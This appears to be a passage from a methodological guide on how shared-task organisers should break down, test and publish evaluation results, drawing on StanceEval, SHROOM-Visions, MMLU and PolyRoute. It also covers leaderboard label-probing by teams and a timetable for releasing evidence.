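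Repeated runs would show whether such gains hold when the seed or prompt changes. Reimers and Gurevych recommend that every team submit at least six runs and that organisers report the mean and standard deviation. This could multiply the cost by six for a team that pays for each answer from a commercial model. It would be cheaper to rank one submission per team and ask only the leading teams for repeated runs and ablations before the overview paper comes out. Until those results are available, organisers can report that ZHR's system had the highest score in Track 2 and that it retrieved examples, but not that it won because it retrieved examples.

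## Breaking scores down by category

JLShen's system won StanceEval's Track 1 but labelled only 4 of the 34 None tweets correctly. The overview paper does not report this figure, although readers can calculate it from the results table. A per-category breakdown gives separate scores for each class, language, error type or data source, and would have shown the problem directly.

### How to make a category table

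1. Before seeing any results, choose the categories and the smallest category in which to rank systems. Tag every test item without looking at the systems' answers.
2. For each category, print the support and each system's precision, recall and F1, with a 95% interval.
3. Add a confusion matrix for at least the leading systems.
4. Print the scores for categories that are too small, but mark them as unranked.

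Some categories, such as the class or the language, come with the data, but others need planning. Küpers (2026), in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, describes a planned test of translation from English into two dialects of Oshiwambo, a group of languages spoken in Namibia and Angola. The 600 English sentences carry tags for eleven known difficulties, such as negation, idioms and polite forms of address. An earlier version with 423 sentences had too few examples for some tags, so the project is writing new sentences until every tag has at least 30. A sentence can have several tags, so the scores for different tags are not independent.

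The minimum number of items a category needs for ranking systems depends on the gap the organisers want to detect. If two systems usually disagree on 20% of items, detecting a gap of 10 accuracy points requires about 157 items, according to the formula for the minimum detectable difference. Few categories in a typical shared task are that large, so most category tables will show which categories are hard for systems but not which system is best in each.

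The confusion matrix shows which mistakes cause a low score. Low recall on None could mean that a system labels news reports as Favor, as Against, or some as each, and a user might find one of these much more harmful than the others.

### Recovering the None scores in StanceEval

For every team, Albalawi and colleagues publish F_avg3, which averages the F1 scores of all three classes, and F_avg2, which leaves out None. Multiplying each average by its number of classes and subtracting leaves only None:

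F1 for None = 3 × F_avg3 − 2 × F_avg2

These are the results for the top seven teams in Track 1.

| Rank | Team | 3 × F_avg3 | 2 × F_avg2 | F1 for None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | JLShen | 1.9938 | 1.7988 | 0.195 |
| 2 | ZHR | 2.0586 | 1.7920 | 0.267 |
| 3 | NAMAA | 2.0166 | 1.7438 | 0.273 |
| 4 | Saigum | 1.9371 | 1.7370 | 0.200 |
| 5 | HardStance | 2.0238 | 1.7322 | 0.292 |
| 6 | Thakaa | 2.0376 | 1.7044 | 0.333 |
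| 7 | phonghoang | 1.6863 | 1.6862 | 0.000 |

Rounding can put each published score off by up to 0.00005, so the None scores can be off by up to 5 × 0.00005 = 0.00025. The subtraction gives phonghoang a None score of 0.0001, but the true score must be zero, because a single correct None label would have given an F1 of at least 2/(34 + 352) = 0.005. The team came seventh of 21 without labelling any None tweets correctly. Thakaa has the highest None score, 0.333.

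Readers can also work out the counts behind the F1 scores. There are 34 None tweets, so a system that labels P tweets None and gets TP of them right has an F1 of 2TP/(34 + P). JLShen's score must be between 0.19475 and 0.19525, and 4 right out of 7 fits, since 8/41 = 0.1951. The next possibility is 8 right out of 48, which would mean 40 tweets wrongly labelled None and 26 None tweets missed. That is 66 errors, but JLShen's accuracy allows only 50.

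Two pairs of counts fit both ZHR's None score and its accuracy: 6 right out of 11, and 8 right out of 26. ZHR must have got 6 None tweets right, because with 8 out of 26 it would have confused Favor with Against on only 7 tweets, and its F_avg2 would have been at least 0.908 instead of the published 0.896.

Subtracting these from the total number of correct labels, 302 for JLShen and 301 for ZHR, gives most of the confusion matrix.

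| Outcome | JLShen | ZHR |
|---|---|---|
| None tweets labelled None | 4 | 6 |
| None tweets labelled Favor or Against | 30 | 28 |
| Favor and Against tweets labelled correctly | 298 | 295 |
| Favor and Against tweets given the opposite stance | 17 | 18 |
| Favor and Against tweets labelled None | 3 | 5 |

JLShen was right on 94% of the tweets that express a stance and 12% of those that do not (labelled "None"). The "None" tweets make up about a tenth of the test set but account for 30 of the system's 50 errors.

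This analysis depends on the four decimals in the published table. With only two, each None score would be uncertain by 0.025 in either direction, and the counts would be much harder to determine.

### Why the None scores are so low

The official metric gives teams a reason to avoid the None label. When a tweet could be either Favor or None, labelling it None gets no credit in F_avg2, even if the label is right. Labelling it Favor adds 1 to the denominator of the Favor F1 and, if the label is right, 2 to the numerator. This raises the expected score whenever the probability that the tweet is Favor is more than half the current Favor F1. If that F1 is 0.90, the threshold is about 45%, so choosing Favor can raise the expected score even when None is slightly more likely.

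Albalawi and colleagues report that systems tuned for F_avg2 often leaned towards predicting a stance. They also report that the Nabra team tried several methods to improve its None results. These methods raised F_avg3 but lowered the scores for Favor and Against, so the team did better in the official ranking without them. The low None scores may therefore partly reflect how teams tuned their systems, and the same models might do better on None if they were tuned for a different metric.

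The metric is not the whole explanation, since the organisers also used it in Track 2, where the same subtraction gives a None F1 of 0.758 for ZHR and 0.730 for JLShen. The None tweets about women driving seem either harder to recognise or less reliably labelled. Organisers could check the labels by rescoring only the None tweets on which all three annotators agreed.

A neutral class can also be the easiest. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* gives class scores for five models on two other stance datasets. On VAST, Neutral was every model's best class, with F1 scores from 77.9 to 83.9. On ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6 had the highest F1 of the five models on both Favor and Against but the lowest on Neutral.

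| Model, on ZS-CSD | Against | Favor | Neutral | Mean of Against and Favor | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 79.5 | 82.7 | 58.7 | 81.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.8 | 77.5 | 64.0 | 76.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.6 | 51.2 | 64.9 | 52.9 | 56.9 |

GPT-5.6 leads Claude Sonnet 5 by 4.5 points on a two-class average like StanceEval's, but by only 1.2 on the three-class average. Neither average shows that another model, far behind these two, was the best at recognising neutral texts.

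### Why the None scores do not rank JLShen and ZHR

ZHR's F1 for None is 7.2 points above JLShen's, but the gap comes from two tweets. Applying the single-class variance formula to the recovered counts gives a standard error of 8.3 points for JLShen and 8.7 for ZHR. The Wilson intervals are 0.08 to 0.40 for JLShen and 0.14 to 0.46 for ZHR.

A paired test would not help. In the best case for ZHR, it got the same four None tweets right as JLShen and two more. The exact McNemar test would then have a 2 to 0 split, giving p = 0.5. Any other overlap would make the evidence weaker.

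The evidence that both systems are weak on None is much stronger. The 95% interval for recall is 5% to 27% for JLShen and 8% to 34% for ZHR. Even the upper bounds are far too low for a newspaper that wants to filter out news reports before counting opinions.

### Why F1 changes with the size of a class

Comparing F1 scores between categories is harder than comparing systems within one category. Suppose a system finds 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows the F1 score it would get on three sets of 1,000 posts that differ only in how many are harmful.

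| Harmful posts | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 0.640 | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 0.246 | 0.800 | 0.376 |

Recall stays the same because it depends only on the harmful posts. Precision falls because false alarms come from the harmless posts, which increasingly outnumber the harmful ones, and the lower precision pulls F1 down. If the three rows were three languages, a reader might conclude that the system barely works in the last one, even though its recall and false-alarm rate are the same in all three.

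Opitz describes prevalence calibration, which rescales the counts in the confusion matrix so that every gold class has the same size. In this example, calibrated precision is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05) = 0.941 and calibrated F1 is 0.865 for all three sets. These figures are useful for comparing categories. The uncalibrated precision of 0.246 is still the right figure for a moderator who has to check the flagged posts in the last set, since about three out of four of them will be harmless.

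Class size cannot explain the difference between StanceEval's tracks. None tweets make up 10% of the test set in Track 1 and 14% in Track 2, but JLShen's recall of 12% would have limited its F1 for None to 0.21 even if the system had never wrongly labelled a tweet None.

### Leading in every category but not overall

One system can beat another in every category and still have the lower overall score. This is called Simpson's paradox, and it can happen in a contest if teams choose which questions to answer and the organisers score only the answers they receive.

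| System | Easy questions | Hard questions | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 of 100 (95%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 305 of 400 (76.3%) |
| B | 270 of 300 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 330 of 400 (82.5%) |

System A is better on both kinds of question but answered mostly hard ones, so its overall score is 6 points lower. When the two kinds count equally, A leads 82.5% to 75.0%. The same problem arises when organisers average each team's scores over only the tracks it entered.

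If every system has to answer every question, each category has the same weight for all systems, so accuracy cannot reverse in this way, but F1 still can. Suppose two systems look for errors in essays that contain 100 spelling errors and 100 word-choice errors.

| System | Spelling: marked, right, F1 | Word choice: marked, right, F1 | Pooled: marked, right, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 90, 0.947 | 300, 80, 0.400 | 390, 170, 0.576 |
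| B | 100, 94, 0.940 | 30, 25, 0.385 | 130, 119, 0.721 |

System A has a slightly higher F1 than system B for both types of error, but its pooled F1 is far lower. The pooled score is an average of the category scores, each weighted by the number of gold errors plus the number of errors the system marked. System A marked 300 words in the category where it does badly, so that category gets about two thirds of the weight in its pooled score, compared with only about 40% in system B's.

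Both results are correct. A teacher who had to dismiss 220 false alarms from system A would probably prefer the system with the higher pooled F1. Publishing only the pooled F1 would hide that A finds more than three times as many word-choice errors, and publishing only the category F1s would hide most of the false alarms. Printing precision and recall for each category shows both the extra errors found and the false alarms.

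### SHROOM-Visions results by data source

The SHROOM-Visions test set on hallucinations in image descriptions has three parts. The first is a random sample of answers from five image-reading models. The second contains answers that a language model selected to better balance the types of error. People wrote the third part, inserting errors on purpose. The organisers included it because tests built from one generation of models may become less useful when new models replace them.

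*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* ranks the systems separately on each part and compares the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The human-written and pre-selected parts gave similar rankings, with correlations from 0.861 to 0.973 across the four languages and three metrics. Correlations between the random and human-written parts were lower, with a minimum of 0.575 for Chinese on the labelled correlation, the metric that requires systems to identify the type of each error. The table shows some of the scores used to calculate that minimum.

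| Entry | Human-written | Random | Pre-selected | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vroom-vroom | 0.555 | 0.528 | 0.441 | 0.504 |
| TÜRKSAT | 0.531 | 0.487 | 0.442 | 0.484 |
| champ | 0.442 | 0.560 | 0.417 | 0.467 |
| SIT | 0.154 | 0.522 | 0.349 | 0.335 |
| Baseline that marks nothing | 0.048 | 0.480 | 0.264 | 0.255 |

TÜRKSAT came second both overall and on the human-written part, but about 14th on the random part, where it barely beat the baseline. SIT came sixth on the random part and 17th on the human-written part.

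The baseline explains much of this. Its score is the share of answers without errors, which was 48% for the random answers in Chinese and 5% for the human-written ones. A system that marks very little does well on the random answers and badly on the human-written ones.

The random part also separates the systems less. Its scores all fall between 0.442 and 0.560, and a score near 0.5 on its 352 answers has a standard error of up to about 2.7 points. Many neighbouring systems could have swapped places by chance, and that alone would lower the correlation with any other ranking. The correlation of 0.575 is therefore good evidence that the choice of data affects the ranking, but it probably overstates how much the systems' true order changes.

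The overall ranking depends on how the organisers mixed the three parts. The random part, where champ did best, is more relevant for checking the output of a current model, and the other two for catching errors in answers already known to be suspicious.

### Unmarked answers in SHROOM-Visions

The overview also compares how often annotators and systems found nothing to mark.

| Language | Answers without annotated errors | Answers left unmarked by systems | Smallest possible share of flawed answers missed |
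|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.5% | 31.8% | 19% |
| French | 16.8% | 30.7% | 17% |
| Italian | 16.3% | 32.9% | 20% |
| Chinese | 25.5% | 46.0% | 27% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In English, even if the systems left every clean answer unmarked, they also left unmarked another 16.3% of all answers, which must contain errors. Since 84.5% of answers contain errors, the systems on average marked nothing in at least 19% of the flawed ones. The true share is higher if they also marked some clean answers. These averages include at least one team whose scores match those of the baseline that marks nothing, so the best systems may miss far fewer flawed answers.

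A confusion matrix for each system would give the exact figures, with clean and flawed answers in the rows and unmarked and marked answers in the columns. The organisers recommend that future contests give a separate score for the decision to leave an answer unmarked.

### SHROOM-Visions results by error type

SHROOM-Visions also reports precision, recall and F1 for each type of error. The table gives the F1 scores, with the mean taken over the participating systems.

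| Type of error | Mean, English | Best, English | Range of means, four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of items | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.272–0.349 |
| Misread text in the image | 0.209 | 0.516 | 0.188–0.209 |
| Wrong description of something visible | 0.122 | 0.338 | 0.112–0.141 |
| Invented object or event | 0.110 | 0.319 | 0.110–0.142 |
| Other | 0.049 | 0.239 | 0.013–0.049 |

Systems did best on miscounting and next best on misread text in all four languages. This consistency makes the pattern more credible than a single row would. However, the four languages are not independent tests, because many of the teams entered all four with similar systems and the organisers translated the questions from the same English sources.

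The pattern does not show that miscounting is inherently easier to detect, because a type's F1 depends partly on how common it is, and the table omits the support for each type. The table also has no confidence intervals. Its margins are standard deviations across systems, which show how much the teams differed, not how precise each score is.

The best precision and the best recall for a type can also come from different systems. For miscounting in Chinese, the best precision was 0.780 and the best recall 0.845. A system with both would have an F1 of 0.811, but the best F1 was 0.588. Combining the best figure from each column would greatly overestimate what any one system achieved.

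### Differences between subjects in MMLU

A category can also be uninformative because all the systems score about the same. Neuhof and Benjamini also constructed separate rank intervals for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The intervals separated several groups of models in clinical knowledge, but almost all of the intervals overlapped in virology, even though each subject had 100 questions.

Someone choosing a model for virology should therefore not rely on its place in the overall ranking, and these 100 questions offer little help in choosing a better model. The models may still differ in how much virology they know, since ambiguous questions, or models whose strengths differ from question to question, would also produce wide intervals.

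The width of the intervals again depends on the sampling unit. Within a subject, the intervals were narrower when Neuhof and Benjamini treated the 100 instruction wordings, rather than the questions, as the sample. Those intervals describe how the models would compare on the same 100 questions with new wordings, but most readers want to know how they would compare on new questions about the subject.

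They also ranked the models on only the informative subjects, dropping any subject where at least 14 of the 15 models could plausibly be in the top three. This removed 27 of the 57 subjects. Choosing subjects and ranking models with the same data can produce false differences, so they split the usual 5% error rate into 1.5% for choosing the subjects and 3.5% for the final ranking. The new ranking is easier to read, but it describes the models only on subjects where they clearly differ. For a user whose questions cover all 57, it exaggerates how much the choice of model matters.

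### Small categories and many comparisons

PolyRoute, a benchmark for sending customer messages to the right department, has between 21 and 30 messages in each of its 12 languages. One message changes accuracy by almost four points, and Khan and K S decline to rank systems by language. They calculate that if two systems disagree on 25% of 26 messages, the smallest detectable gap at the 1% level is about 34 points. The gap can't be larger than the 25% on which the systems disagree, so a test of that size cannot reach 80% power.

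Very large differences are still detectable. On the 28 Arabic messages, a model developed for English was right on 9 and the multilingual version on 25. Even in the worst case, where the two shared no errors, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.0009. The difference would remain significant after correcting for 12 languages, if the researchers had planned to compare these two models. But 13 systems form 78 pairs, which makes 936 comparisons across the 12 languages. In the worst case, the Arabic result would not remain significant after a Holm correction for all of them.

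Picking out the worst language creates a problem similar to picking out the winner. PolyRoute's best fine-tuned system got 11 of 322 messages wrong. Its worst language was Bengali, where it got 3 of 26 wrong (88% accuracy). If 11 errors were spread at random over 12 languages of equal size, at least one language would have three or more errors about 59% of the time. The Bengali score is therefore no evidence that the system is worse in Bengali than in other languages.

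One solution is to combine small categories into larger ones. The released multilingual model, before any fine-tuning for the task, scored 56% on 27 Hindi messages, with a 95% interval of 37% to 72%. It scored 63% on all 81 messages in Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, with an interval of 52% to 73%, and 79% on the languages written in Latin letters. The combined score is more precise than the Hindi score, but it doesn't show how well the model does in Hindi. Organisers should choose the groups before seeing the scores, because afterwards it is easy to find a grouping that exaggerates a difference.

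The Ongiini project has the same problem with its eleven tags. Its headline ranking will use 180 of the 600 sentences, which leaves about nine for most tags. Küpers plans to leave the per-tag scores out of that ranking and publish them with confidence intervals and a note about the small samples. If a system gets 6 of 9 items right, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 35% to 88%. A system would need to lead another by at least six of the nine items to be significantly more accurate. The planned tests use a graded translation score rather than right-or-wrong counts, so they may detect slightly smaller differences.

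A difference in a category that someone noticed only after seeing the results is a reason to run a new test. With enough data, an analyst can look for differences in one half of the test set and test them in the other. This concern applies less to the None scores in StanceEval, because None was one of the task's three labels from the start.

### Claims a breakdown can support or refute

Rejecting a claim about a system's quality usually takes fewer items than ranking systems. Suppose the newspaper needs a system that recognises at least 80% of news reports as None. The 34 None tweets are too few to separate JLShen from ZHR, but they are enough to reject both, because their recall intervals end at 27% and 34%. The organisers could have published this result beside the ranking without saying which of the two was better.

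It takes more data to support a claim that a system is good enough. PolyRoute's best fine-tuned system was right on all 28 Russian messages, but the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 88% to 100%. A company that could tolerate errors on 15% of messages might accept this as evidence, while one that could tolerate only 5% would need a larger test. A claim that a system works in all 12 languages is even harder to support, because the lower end of every language's interval has to meet the standard.

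A claim that one system is better than another in a category needs a paired test on the items in that category. To show that a system has a particular advantage on sarcastic tweets, for example, an analyst has to test whether its lead on sarcastic tweets is larger than its lead on the others. Finding that the lead is significant on sarcastic tweets but not on the others is not enough.

A breakdown is weaker evidence about why a category is difficult, because categories often differ in several ways. PolyRoute's released multilingual model had its highest score, 95%, on Portuguese. But only 2 of the 22 Portuguese messages belong to the department "other", compared with 8 of the 28 Spanish ones. That department seems to be the hardest to identify, since an independent language model agreed with the gold label on 92% of its messages, compared with 99% of those for billing and technical support.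 The high Portuguese score may therefore come from the mix of departments and not from the language. Comparing the languages within each department would separate the two explanations, but PolyRoute has too few messages, with ten or fewer for each combination of language and department.

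## Releasing the evidence behind the table

StanceEval's results table contains three scores for each team. Readers can use them to work out how many None tweets JLShen labelled correctly, but not to test the 0.34-point gap between JLShen and ZHR in Track 1 or compare the two systems on sarcastic tweets. Either calculation would take a few minutes with the teams' predictions, which the organisers had to collect anyway to compute the scores.

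### What readers need to recompute the results

| What to release | A calculation that is impossible without it |
|---|---|
| Every team's predictions | A paired test of an F1 gap |
| Item identifiers | A count of the tweets that only one of two systems got right |
| Gold labels, or a service that scores new files | The F1 of a system built after the contest |
| The scorer and its version | An exact check of a published score |
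| Category tags | Each system's F1 on sarcastic tweets |
| Each annotator's labels | The ranking on tweets where all annotators agreed |
| The exclusion rules, with the excluded entries and their scores | The ranking under a different rule |

Albalawi and colleagues state that the StanceEval test data are public, but they do not mention releasing the systems' predictions. The annotators labelled the test tweets for sarcasm as well as stance, so readers would need only the predictions to break the results down by sarcasm. They could also score the systems with a different metric, as Opitz did for 37 systems from SemEval-2017.

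The StanceEval organisers excluded 7 of the 28 teams that submitted to Track 1 from the results table, and 6 of the 19 in Track 2. The overview paper gives the reasons for exclusion but not how many teams each reason applied to, so readers cannot tell whether an unregistered team had a better system than JLShen's.

Individual annotators' labels can matter as much as the choice of metric. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, studied contests in which systems analyse medical images, for example by outlining a tumour. In four tasks from 2015, they could rank the systems separately against each annotator's outlines. The two annotators' rankings differed in 15% to 62% of the 13 pairs compared, depending on the metric.

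### A minimal file layout

The most useful file has one row for each system and item. In this invented example, two systems have labelled six tweets.

| System | Item | Predicted | Gold | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Favor | Favor | no |
| A | 2 | Favor | Favor | no |
| A | 3 | Against | Favor | yes |
| A | 4 | Against | Against | no |
| A | 5 | Favor | Against | yes |
| A | 6 | None | None | no |
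| B | 1 | Favor | Favor | no |
| B | 2 | Against | Favor | no |
| B | 3 | Favor | Favor | yes |
| B | 4 | Against | Against | no |
| B | 5 | Against | Against | yes |
| B | 6 | Favor | None | no |

For the main results table, the scorer counts each combination of gold and predicted labels across all of a system's rows and computes the scores from those counts. For category scores, it uses only the rows in that category.

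| Score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| F1 for Favor | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| F1 for Against | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| F1 for None | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| F_avg2 | 0.583 | 0.733 |
| F_avg3 | 0.722 | 0.489 |
| Correct on sarcastic tweets | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Correct on other tweets | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

For a paired test, the analyst matches rows by item number. Only A is right on tweets 2 and 6, and only B is right on tweets 3 and 5, so the split is 2 to 2 and the exact McNemar test gives p = 1. The analyst can also use the matched rows to run a randomisation test or a paired bootstrap of the F1 gap.

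It is better to store the gold labels and tags in a second file with one row per item, so that each label needs correcting only once. This file can also hold each annotator's label and a random number for each author, so that readers can resample by author. A third file, with one row per system, can list the team, its models and outside data, its number of submissions, and the reason for any exclusion. For StanceEval's ranked teams, the predictions would fill 7,392 rows for Track 1 and 8,372 for Track 2, or about half a megabyte in all.

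If a system gives no answer for an item, the file should still include a row for it with a blank prediction. Otherwise a scorer may average over only the items that have answers. Maier-Hein and colleagues (2018) found that 82% of contest tasks gave no rule for missing results. When they rescored the 2015 image segmentation contests, 25% of the 419 systems that had not won could have come first by leaving out their worst cases.

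### What teams can learn from scores and class totals

Teams can also use published details to improve their entries during the contest. According to Albalawi and colleagues, JLShen rebuilt its system's confusion matrices from leaderboard scores and used them when adjusting its predictions. The overview paper doesn't describe the calculation, but a team needs only the three scores, the class totals and its own label counts. For example, JLShen's official Track 1 scores imply, as calculated earlier, 4 correct None labels, 3 wrong ones, and 298 correct labels on Favor and Against tweets.

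F_avg2 usually determines how the 298 correct labels divide between Favor and Against. A correct label adds more to the F1 of the class with the smaller denominator, so only one division fits unless the denominators are nearly equal. The only other unknown is how many of the three wrong None labels are on Favor tweets, from 0 to 3, so at most four confusion matrices fit. These matrices would show the team which kinds of error its system makes most often, but not which tweets it got wrong.

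Probing can reveal one gold label with each extra submission. Suppose a team changes its prediction for one tweet from Favor to Against and submits the file again. Accuracy rises by 0.0028 if the gold label is Against, falls by 0.0028 if it is Favor, and stays the same if it is None. StanceEval's organisers excluded entries from teams that had repeatedly tried to infer the labels, but they do not say how those teams did so.

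For Track 2, Thakaa used the class totals that the organisers had published on the task website. The team had scores from several language models for how well each label suited each tweet. It then applied the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of labels with the highest total score when the number of tweets in each class is fixed. The organisers ranked the entry fourth.

The website's totals for the Trimester System were slightly wrong, with 226 Against tweets instead of 219. If Thakaa's system had to match those totals exactly, it would have mislabelled at least seven tweets even with perfect models. Accurate totals could have given the team a larger advantage.

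### A timetable for publication

Organisers can prevent most of this by choosing when to publish each piece of information.

| Time | Publish | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| With the call for participation | Metric, scorer, submission limit, exclusion rules, licence for the predictions | Test items and class totals |
| While teams submit | Test items and their identifiers | Gold labels, class totals, sarcasm and other category tags, test scores |
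| After the close | All scores to four decimals, predictions, exclusions, gold labels or a scoring service, category tags | Names of teams that were promised anonymity |
| With the overview paper | Annotators' labels, intervals, paired tests | – |
| Later | Corrected gold labels as a new version, late entries marked as late | – |

Releasing the gold labels shortly after the scores gives teams time to report scoring errors while the organisers can still accept a corrected file. If the organisers want a live leaderboard on the test items, they can round its scores to two decimals. One more or one fewer correct tweet in Track 1 would then change the displayed accuracy only about 28% of the time, so teams would learn little from most submissions that change a single prediction. The final table can have four decimals because nobody can submit again by then.

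Publishing the rules early also protects the teams. In the 2017 survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues, several respondents complained that organisers had changed the metric during a contest. MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, introduced a stronger safeguard in 2020 by requiring its contest organisers to put the complete design online before the start. The site keeps earlier versions, so anyone can see what changed. By June 2020, the organisers of 8 of the 28 contests had changed their designs, according to *BIAS* (Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues, 2019). Most were schedule changes, which the researchers attribute to the pandemic.

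A complete design should not include the answers, though. The *BIAS Reporting Guideline*, the checklist that accompanies this work, has an item on the mix of classes in the test data. Before the contest, organisers can describe how they will choose the test items, then publish the number in each class after it closes.

The guideline also has an item on who had access to the test labels and when. Maier-Hein and colleagues mention a past contest in which the annotators of the test data also annotated extra training data for only some teams. Even if the annotators meant no harm, the extra data could have passed on their labelling habits to those teams.

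### Open labels or a hidden test set

Publishing the labels after a contest lets anyone check the results, study the errors and score a new system. But developers may later train models on the labels, as probably happened with the public questions in SemEval-2026 Task 7. Ulmer and colleagues also warn that researchers who keep trying to beat the same benchmark can tune their methods to its test set without intending to.

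A hidden test set slows both problems. The organisers keep the labels private and run a service that scores new files and limits submissions. Readers then depend on that service, which may disappear when its funding ends, and every score it returns still reveals a little about the labels.

Releasing the predictions makes it hard to keep the labels hidden. ZHR was right on 594 of the 644 tweets in Track 2, so anyone with its predictions and the test tweets would have the correct label for 92% of the tweets.

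One compromise is to release the predictions, gold labels and category tags without the texts, and to replace the identifiers with random numbers. Readers could still compute every score and test in the example above, but they could not easily attach a label to a tweet. The protection is weaker if several teams publish their original prediction files, because their combined answers would identify many of the tweets. Readers also could not read the texts that systems got wrong.

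This compromise suits a test set that organisers plan to reuse for years, but open labels are better for a contest that gets new test data each time. StanceEval's organisers took this approach in 2026, using the 2024 contest's data for training and development and writing the new test around targets that the old data did not cover.

### What the existing guidance covers

In 2017, Parra Escartín and colleagues proposed a common framework for NLP shared tasks because they worried that competition would encourage secrecy, conflicts of interest and tuning to the metric. Their draft framework included releasing the results of all participating systems under an agreed licence and making the lower-ranked teams anonymous.

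In a reply, *Sharing Is Caring*, Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017) argue that progress in research matters more than fair competition and that some inequality between teams is unavoidable. They would let organisers compete in their own contests, provided the organisers disclose it, because small contests may otherwise have too few entrants. They also consider closed tracks impractical, since most systems depend on models that someone else trained on outside data.

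Nissim and colleagues propose a main track in which teams may use any code, data or models, provided they then share them with everyone. Teams that cannot share would enter a separate proprietary track. They also want every team to report what did not work, and reviewers to accept only papers that describe their systems clearly and fully.

Leaderboards seldom record all of a paper's results. For *METALEAD*, Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) collected all 3,568 experimental results in 43 machine learning papers. An earlier collection from the same papers, limited to the best results, had 295. The full set includes 1,919 baseline results and 840 for variations on the proposed methods. Readers often need these to judge why a method did well.

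Parra Escartín and colleagues turned their proposal into the Shared Task Organisation Checklist in 2021, after a survey with 175 responses. The checklist consists of questions for organisers, such as whether they will share the scoring scripts and whether teams must release their code. It does not include the 2017 idea of releasing every system's results under a licence.

The next table compares the guidance on three points.

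| Guidance | Uncertainty | Complete results | Category scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parra Escartín and colleagues, 2017 proposal | No item | Release of all systems' results, with lower-ranked teams anonymous | No item |
| Nissim and colleagues | No item | Shared code, data and models, and reports of what failed | No item |
| Parra Escartín and colleagues, 2021 checklist | No item | Questions about sharing, with a top-ranked-only table as an option | No item |
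| Ulmer and colleagues | Mean and standard deviation over runs, and a significance test or Bayesian analysis | Predictions, scoring scripts and individual annotators' labels | Only through optional "model cards" |
| *BIAS Reporting Guideline* | Variability of scores and rankings, and the results of statistical analyses | Scores and number of test submissions for every team | No item on classes, but an analysis of cases that most systems got wrong |

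Ulmer and colleagues wrote their standards for research papers in general, so the standards cover released files well but not contest matters such as excluded entries. They also recommend model cards, short documents that can include a model's results for different groups of people. The BIAS guideline fits contests best, and its item on submission counts would help readers judge the effect of repeated submissions, but it has no item on releasing each system's predictions. Organisers of an NLP contest could combine the standards with the BIAS guideline and add per-class scores.

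Conference rules mainly cover individual papers. According to Parra Escartín and colleagues, by 2021 major NLP conferences were asking reviewers to judge how reproducible a paper's results were and whether the authors had shared their code and data. A shared-task overview paper could do well on both criteria and still omit the predictions of the teams it ranks.

### Do organisers follow the guidance?

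The best evidence comes from medical imaging, where Maier-Hein and colleagues (2018) examined 150 contests with 549 tasks, held up to the end of 2016. The researchers listed 53 facts that readers need, and organisers reported 62% of them for the typical task. Organisers reported on the scoring software for only 26% of tasks, on how they handled uncertainty in the ranking for 7%, and on statistical tests for 6%. They reported less for contests with only a website than for those with a published paper.

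Reporting was much more complete when MICCAI made it a condition of acceptance. For its 2018 and 2019 conferences, organisers had to fill in at least 90% of a shorter list of 40 items. The list included uncertainty and statistical tests but not the scoring software. The median proposal covered all 40 items, and the least complete covered 94%.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the first describes finished contests and the second describes plans. An organiser could fill in the item on statistical tests and never run one. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet had a good way to check whether organisers carried out their plans. The figures do show that organisers can supply the information when a conference requires it.

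For NLP contests, the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. The StanceEval overview paper gives all three scores for every ranked team, which meets part of the BIAS item on complete results, but it reports no statistical tests, submission counts or measures of variability. The SHROOM-Visions organisers did publish intervals, which made it possible to notice a probable error in their resampling.

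### Objections to releasing the evidence

Combining the prediction files should take little work, which matters because many organisers are volunteers with little time after a contest. The files already exist, and a short script can combine them if every team used the same format. Getting permission from 21 teams afterwards would take longer, so organisers should include the licence in the conditions of entry. When Maier-Hein and colleagues asked the organisers of 14 medical imaging contests from 2015 for results on each test case, 13 could provide them.

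The researchers used those results to resample the test cases in 56 tasks, which they could not have done from the published rankings alone. They ranked the systems by the Dice coefficient, which is the F1 formula applied to the points in an image. First place was stable in only 21% of the tasks. In one task, 67% of the losing teams could have come first if the organisers had left out a single test case.

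Privacy and licences may prevent organisers from sharing the texts. In the 2017 survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues, 83% of respondents strongly agreed that contest data should be public afterwards, but some noted that copyright or confidentiality can make this impossible. Others wanted only the test set withheld. A file of labels and random item numbers contains no text, so it is much easier to share. Sensitive labels, such as political opinions, still need care because a tweet's real identifier leads to its author. In tasks where systems copy out passages, organisers can release the passages' positions instead of their words.

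Some teams fear that a low rank will harm their reputation or funding. Parra Escartín and colleagues suggested in 2017 that companies might stay away or withdraw for this reason. They also suggested that organisers could report only the top half of the ranking. In a sample of about 100 contests, Nissim and colleagues found that teams with a company member finished, on average, about a fifth of the way down the table, while other teams finished near the middle. This is consistent with weaker company teams withdrawing, but companies may also rank higher because they have more computers and data.

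Reporting only the top half of the table would remove useful evidence. In StanceEval's Track 1, the three teams that the organisers describe as mainly fine-tuning smaller Arabic models came 14th, 17th and 20th. Without those rows, readers could not see that this approach did worse than prompting large models.

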